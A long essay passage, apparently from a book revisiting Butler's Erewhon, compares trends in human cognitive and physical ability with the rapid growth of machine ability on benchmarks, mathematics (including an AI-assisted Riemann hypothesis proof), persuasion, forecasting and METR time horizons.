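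After these corrections the two trends matched. Within families, scores rose by about 0.20 points a year up to people born in 1975, then fell by about 0.33 points a year. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that any genetic effect was negligible and that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, though they don't know what.

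### Do the scores track ability?

The Norwegian army has used the same mental test since 1954. Scores rose until 1993 and later fell, but in the analysis by Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, general mental ability, or *g*, explains neither change. Psychologists use *g* to summarise the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If *g* had risen, scores on every part of the army's test should have risen, roughly in proportion to how strongly each part depends on it. Instead, the rise came mainly from the part on completing patterns of figures, and the later fall came mainly from the parts on words and arithmetic.

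Some of this decline may reflect outdated tests, since a vocabulary test from 1954 contains words that young men no longer meet. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of conscript testing, also reports that Storsve and colleagues attributed part of the Norwegian decline to people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. If they are right, people have become worse at arithmetic partly because they rely on machines that surpassed them at it long ago.

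Some psychologists call such gains "hollow", meaning that people have become better at particular puzzles without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, disagree, although the gains in their own data were also uneven. Among 1,187 children tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999, overall scores rose by about three points a decade. But on eight of the eleven parts of the test, the change was larger or smaller than a rise in *g* alone would predict. They reply that nobody calls the damage from brain injury or iodine deficiency hollow, though it also affects some abilities more than others.

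This reply seems right for a comparison with machines, because machines overtake people one task at a time, so a human gain on one task counts for that task whether or not *g* has moved. Losses count as well, and recent changes go both ways. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis by a team in Vienna that runs to 2025, found changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. It also warns that tests often do not measure quite the same thing in different generations, which makes all such trends hard to interpret. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* reports that US scores fell on abstract patterns and number series, hardly moved on verbal reasoning, and rose on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, perhaps because of video games. The overall American trend is also disputed, since Flynn and a colleague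 reported in 2018 that scores there had kept rising at the old rate until 2014.

### Reading and arithmetic

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests adults on skills closer to ordinary work than IQ puzzles are, such as understanding a text or using numbers. Its latest survey, in 2023, covered 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had taken part before. Among those 27, literacy improved significantly over about a decade only in Finland and Denmark, held steady in 14 and declined in 11, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. Numeracy improved in eight countries.

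The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports that in most countries the weakest tenth of adults got worse at reading while the top tenth improved. *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, also from the OECD, finds that almost one adult in three now has low skills in literacy, numeracy or both. Whether human powers have grown alongside machines therefore depends on which people we compare with the machines. A program now has to read better than before to match the best readers, but not to match the average adult, whose reading has stayed at the same level or, in some countries, declined. The survey covers too short a period to show how much further the best readers will improve.

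There is no clear sign that young people will reverse this. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, reports results from the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Across OECD countries, reading scores were 28 points lower than in 2015 and mathematics scores were 22 points lower, while science scores were roughly stable. Longer screen time and less reading for pleasure accompanied the fall in reading, but so did pandemic school closures, and the correlation can't separate their effects.

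### The mile

Athletic records are a much cleaner measure because the mile and the second have not changed. The first official world record for the men's mile, ratified in 1913, was John Paul Jones's 4 minutes 14.4 seconds. Roger Bannister ran 3:59.4 in 1954, about 15 seconds faster, and Hicham El Guerrouj took off another 16 seconds when he ran 3:43.13 in 1999. His record still stood 26 years later, at the end of 2025.

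A stopwatch does have a natural zero, so we can calculate a growth rate. Between 1913 and 1999 the record speed rose by about 14%, or 0.15% a year. That is close to the 0.1% assumed for people in the invented example of machines catching up, and the record has not improved since 1999. Better bodies don't explain all of the gain. Bannister ran on cinders and trained around his medical studies, whereas El Guerrouj was a full-time professional running on a synthetic track, in a sport that by then recruited from most of the world.

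The best athlete alive is also an extreme case, and extremes rise when more people compete, so the record may overstate how much ordinary people have improved. Butler's author was right not to expect much growth in physical powers.

### Improving people on purpose

All of these changes were by-products. People might do better if they set out to enhance themselves, and Butler's author did not consider any means of doing so faster than upbringing.

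One method is to choose among embryos. A couple using in vitro fertilisation often has several, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA and estimate, from many small genetic differences, which would score highest on a trait. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what this might do for IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Suppose that the predicted scores of one couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain from picking the best of *n* embryos is then

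gain = 7.5 × E(n)

where E(n) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *n* random draws will be. For two embryos E is 0.56, which gives 4.2 points. For ten it is 1.54, which gives 11.5 points, and for a hundred it is 2.51, which gives 18.8. The returns diminish quickly: ten times as many embryos do not even double the gain.

The figure of 7.5 depends on geneticists being able to predict far more than they can. Using the predictors available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points, but the uncertainty was so great that the chosen embryo would often not be the most able sibling. Predictors have improved since, and in 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was advertising gains of more than six points. Nobody can check the company's claim until the children are old enough to test.

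The delay matters more than the size of the gain. A child born in 2027 will leave university in about 2049, and only a small minority of births involve in vitro fertilisation. Shulman and Bostrom also considered selection over several generations in the laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from embryonic stem cells. This might raise scores by far more than anyone has ever recorded, but the resulting child would still need twenty years to grow up. By contrast, GPT-5 came only about two years after GPT-4 and more than doubled its predecessor's score on the test of general ability that Hendrycks and colleagues devised.

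Brain-computer interfaces, which avoid the wait, are electrodes, usually implanted in the brain, that pick up nerve-cell activity so that a computer can translate it into text or cursor movements. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, though the computer got about a quarter of them wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink, an American company, reported that its first participant controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second.

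These results are wonderful for people who cannot speak or move, but the implants are still slower than speech. English speakers converse at around 160 words a minute, and Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits a second. So far, the implants restore part of an ability that most people already have. A faster connection would not by itself make anyone reason better. It would make the user more of what Butler's second Erewhonian called a "machinate mammal", with quicker access to a computer that does some of the reasoning.

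### Does using machines weaken people?

The defender of machines in *Erewhon* feared that they would make people worse by sparing the body from natural selection. In his 1863 letter, Butler had instead forecast that man would continue to exist under the machines' care, "nay even to improve". Taylor and Dorin show that later writers preferred the gloomy version. George Eliot took it up in 1879. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, a machine meets all their bodily needs, and they have become physically feeble. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence.

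Butler imagined a hereditary decline, and the data on Norwegian brothers are evidence against one over the period they cover. People now worry about decline within a single lifetime, through disuse. That could happen much faster, but practice might also reverse it.

The study that has attracted the most attention, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at four centres in Poland where experienced endoscopists use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

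It is unclear whether the AI caused the drop, because doctors were not randomly assigned to use the system and there was no comparison group of centres without it. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. If the AI was the cause, experts lost a fifth of their success rate within months, which would be alarming enough to justify a randomised trial. Until then, the result is weak evidence for any general claim about deskilling.

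Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked, and a third group had a tutor version that teachers had set up to give hints and withhold the solution. During practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems than those with books alone, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. Then everyone took an exam without help. The plain chatbot group did 17% worse than the book group, while the tutor group did about the same as the book group.

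Unlike the Polish study, which measured the loss of an existing skill, this experiment measured a failure to acquire one. The chatbot did the part of the work that students would have learned from. The tutor removed that harm and improved students' practice, but it produced no measurable gain on the unaided exam, which is the result that matters in judging whether AI adds to human powers.

The clearest evidence of a gain comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, and used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Players began to make significantly better decisions after such programs appeared in the second half of the 2010s. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves tended to be better than the old ones.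 Some of the improvement may be memorised imitation, but not all of it is. Because the study also used a program to rate the moves, players who copy the program's style will score well.

The Go players probably differ from the students because professionals must still play their matches alone. They study with the machine and then have to find the moves without it, thousands of times, against opponents who punish mistakes. A doctor or a student with a machine always at hand has no such test unless somebody arranges one. This evidence suggests that Butler's fear comes true when people who hand a task to a machine also stop practising it. Go players have improved by studying the machines' play, but the machines still beat them.

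### What people can do together

So far the comparison has been with individuals working alone, which leaves out most of how humans have advanced since 1872. Children still don't learn differential calculus from their nurses, but many seventeen-year-olds now learn it at school, with brains no better than their great-great-grandparents had. Inventing calculus took Newton and Leibniz, but ordinary teachers could pass it on once it was in books.

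Groups of people can also do what no member could do alone. About a hundred mathematicians published thousands of pages of proof over half a century to list all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Hardly anyone has read the whole proof. Vaccination campaigns, courts and airlines also depend on knowledge spread across many people and documents.

Output per person is a crude measure of what people can do together. In the United States it has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, which multiplies it nearly twentyfold in 150 years. That 2% is more than ten times the growth rate of the mile record, and at that pace people would stay ahead of the machines in the invented example. So if "man's powers" include libraries, laboratories and firms, Butler's author was wrong to say that nobody could count on an advance, because those powers have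 grown steadily ever since he wrote.

Steady progress now takes much more effort, which weakens this defence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People have kept up the pace by adding researchers, but they can't do that indefinitely as populations level off.

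Much of the twentyfold increase came from machines, and people can claim credit for that part only while the machines depend on them. People also no longer have the store of knowledge to themselves, because the systems that now compete with them learned from the same books and papers. A person still needs some twenty years to absorb a small part of that store, and the next person has to start from nothing, whereas an engineer can copy a trained system in minutes.

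## In which kinds of mental work have machines overtaken people?

Machines have overtaken people at one kind of mental work after another, beginning with arithmetic. By the 1950s electronic computers could do sums thousands of times faster than people who calculated for a living. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Both men played without help, and each machine could do nothing except play its one game.

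### Tests that machines used to fail

Outside games, comparing people with machines at mental work usually requires a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, writes tests that are fairly easy for people and hard for machines. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation tried the puzzles on about 400 members of the public. The average person solved 60% of the puzzles they attempted, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best AI systems at the time scored in the low single digits. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, well above the average person but below the 100% that the group solved between them.

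ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many moves this takes. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

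Astra has two scores because it was tested with two harnesses. A model needs a harness to play a game. This is a program that passes it the state of the game, carries out the moves it chooses, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing long records. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. The lower score should be used to compare Astra with other models. The higher one may be fairer for a comparison with people, since they bring their own memories to the game, provided that OpenAI did not build those features around games like these. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

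FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems that could take a specialist weeks and whose answers a computer can check. The best AI system at the time scored about 5%. By September 2026 the AI system Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch now considers the tier too easy to be useful.

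We know less about how people would do. In 2025 Epoch gave easier FrontierMath problems to eight teams of mathematicians, about forty people in all, who had four and a half hours and access to the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems and the teams together solved 35%, while o4-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, solved about 22%. Specialists with months to work would do far better, since specialists wrote the problems. On Tier 4, machines have therefore overtaken any one mathematician working under a time limit, but nobody has tested them against the whole profession without a time limit.

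### Faulty questions

Benchmarks contain mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a system's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a perfect programmer could lose about 16% of the marks for correct work. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Nobody knows how much these errors offset each other, so we can't tell from a SWE-bench Verified score whether a model programs better than a person.

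The errors in FrontierMath weaken the conclusion less. Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 5% on the whole set would have solved about 9% of the sound ones, still far below 97.6%. A leak would be more worrying, because OpenAI commissioned many of the problems and has had access to their solutions.

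### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem. The most famous unsolved problem in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) are spread among the whole numbers. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln(*x*) is prime, and adding up these chances for the numbers up to *x* estimates how many primes there are below *x*. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498.

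In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in this estimate with the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s* where the sum itself makes no sense. He conjectured that wherever the function equals zero, apart from an easily understood family of zeros at the negative even numbers, the real part of *s* is exactly ½. If he was right, the estimate is never out by much more than the square root of *x*. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as the mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out.

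On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's AI model Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The code also proves the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which govern how primes are spread through sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

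Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he supplied the starting point. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One method, which Sergei Stepanov introduced, is to construct a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points to be counted. The number of zeros such a function can have is limited, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and by his own account he guided the work to the corresponding setting for primes.

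This led the pair to long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link serves the same purpose as one extra zero. Claude proposed how long the chain should be (about √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X) and did most of the technical work that followed, in a field where Alpöge says he has little expertise. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2^100 must be either zero or enormous, so showing that it is small proves that it is zero.

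Business Today reports that the whole collaboration took about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders can't divide the credit exactly. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that Claude was clearly not working autonomously. An earlier attempt also suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked about the hypothesis, had failed to resolve it but had found a lesser result, which Alpöge examined afterwards. This is only a loose comparison because the model and the amount of effort may have changed by November.

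### Checking a proof that nobody has read

To use Lean, a mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and every step precisely enough for a small program called the kernel to check whether each step follows from the axioms. The check doesn't depend on the prover's reputation, so it doesn't matter that Claude sometimes makes mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this rigid, literal software with modern AI models, which are statistical.

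Code that passes could still prove the wrong thing if a careless or dishonest author defined the Riemann hypothesis as something easier. But Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

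The proof's 17 million lines might also contain an unproved assumption. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and searched them for one. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel could still have a bug, so Rubinstein and others ran the proof through kernels that different people had written independently. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

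On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof, and declared "full confidence" that it was correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. The proof could be wrong only if several separate programs shared a fault that let the same error through, which is very unlikely. Many proofs in ordinary journals have had much less scrutiny.

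### What is still missing

Alpöge did not publish a paper that people could read. He wrote in a note that Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages, still more than anyone will read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

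The proof has become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems, and the compact version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages, but reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove, and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. Other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed them in full.

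By about 1 December nobody had reported a serious error, according to Root.cz. Axiom Math, another group, announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions, but that result depends on three outside theorems, and someone still has to check that they are stated correctly in the code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence for or against the proof.

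It is not yet clear whether the proof contains new ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says it appears at first glance to use "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, in which mathematicians recognised many familiar ideas. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a very skilful use of existing techniques. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes both men and adds that many researchers had expected a proof to require a new theory.

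Alpöge, a mathematician working with Claude, succeeded where the rest of the profession had failed for 167 years. Yates thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. I would make the narrower claim that a specialist with Claude overtook all the specialists without it. In Butler's terms, Claude was one of Alpöge's limbs, though a strange one, because it did reasoning that Alpöge could not follow.

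There may also be an unaided human proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for nearly twelve years without AI. The draft is unfinished, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is right, one person was able to solve the problem unaided, but took about a hundred times as long.

### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

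The division of labour was in dispute before November. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another of the Millennium problems is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

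Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for about a year. On 31 August Alpöge posted two words of Latin online, and people at OpenAI took them to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI set its own model to work the next day and had an answer within a week. Business Today, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

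OpenAI agrees that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been following. Some critics also accuse OpenAI of exploiting unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into its tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing, and nobody has published evidence that settles the dispute.

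Neither side invented the basic strategy. The European Mathematical Society (2026) points out that OpenAI's solution closely follows one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement.

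OpenAI's machines finished in a week what a small team of experts, who were also using AI, had not finished in a year. This was a victory in speed, though a very expensive one. It is weaker evidence that machines can find a new direction on their own, because people had already found this one.

### Counting the failures

The list of successes is now long. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. But companies choose which results to publish, so the list doesn't show how many problems the machines failed to solve.

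FrontierMath Erdős gives the AI a fixed budget to work on 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI solved two, or about 3%. Everyone who had tried these problems before had failed, and a good mathematician with the same list and a comparable budget would probably solve none. Machines can therefore be better than nearly every individual at solving open problems while still failing at most of those they are given.

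### Persuasion

Experimenters can only measure an argument's persuasiveness by its effect on listeners. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates, some against another participant and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about as well as the human debaters. They were members of the public, however, with no particular skill at debate.

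In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more convincing result, because people can tell an experimenter they have changed their mind without giving anything up.

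This puts machines ahead of experts at persuading people who have agreed to take part in a study. A doorstep canvasser also has to keep people from shutting the door, a separate skill that the experiment did not test.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests guard against leaks, since nobody knows the answers when the forecasts go in. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects probabilities of future events from people and AI models and scores them once the outcomes are known. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

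In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after an adjustment for question difficulty (lower scores are better). It beat the combined forecast of a group from the general public but not that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

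An open tournament produced a similar result. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public contest to forecast current events, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants, behind several people. Both results are more than a year old, which is a long time at the current pace of progress, so they are stronger evidence that machines have overtaken the average forecaster than that the best forecasters are still ahead.

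### What does winning at one task show?

We reasonably expect someone who wins a mathematics prize to learn a new job quickly, because people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as *g*, or general intelligence, but they found it by testing people, and a machine need not share it. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion at chess, could not play draughts.

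Today's models are much less narrow than that. One model can write programs, prove theorems and argue about politics, so success at one of these tasks is some evidence of ability at the others, though weaker evidence than it would be in a person. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof is an example of this uneven ability, because Claude helped find an argument that had eluded everyone but then could not explain it in a form anyone could use.

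Machines have done well in games, mathematics and much of programming partly because a computer can quickly and easily check whether an attempt has succeeded, so a machine can make millions of attempts and learn from the results. Overtaking people in one such field is good evidence that machines will soon overtake them in others. It is much weaker evidence about work where success takes months to show or where people disagree about what success is, and machines still fail at many real projects of that sort. Persuasion falls in between, because donations are easy to count but it is hard to tell whether the listeners were right to give.

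## How fast is machine ability growing?

Butler's author based his forecast on how quickly machines were improving, but he had no way to measure that speed. Scores on a single test are a poor measure because each test soon becomes too easy, as FrontierMath's hardest level did after fourteen months. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead rates AI systems by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete.

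### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a financial program run thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task.

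Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. The decline is gradual. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model completes 80% of twelve-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

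A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People often failed too, succeeding in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. A model that completes half the tasks of a given length is therefore not necessarily half as good as a person.

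| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

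The first four rows come from tables METR (2026) published in January, before its March correction of a fitting mistake that had modestly inflated recent values. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the about three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, which is eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

The last two intervals are very wide. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR has insisted the results are extremely noisy. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but the newest models complete nearly every task. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

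In November 2026 METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities have kept growing exponentially, but that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

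### Why the doubling times differ

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026 METR re-measured 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. If growth has sped up, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But a shorter period contains fewer models, so one unusually good model can change the estimated trend.

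The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new set of tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, which is largely why the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven scale of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range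 between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years came from the uneven scale.

That can't explain the growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 346 days apart. The horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling every 97 days. The doubling time would be 144 days if Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval and 57 days if it were at the top. Even 144 days is well short of seven months, so growth on these tasks probably sped up. About four months seems the most reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time, since the 89-day figure depends on a handful of noisy measurements.

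### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, nearly 14 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon has to double about 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)) to reach a working month.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | spring 2028 |

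Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of extrapolation in 2025 and arrived at a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that Opus 4.6 started at 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, growth to the same level would take 20 months instead of 15 if it started at 5.3 hours, and 5 months if it started at 66 hours, so the date is uncertain even if we know the rate exactly.

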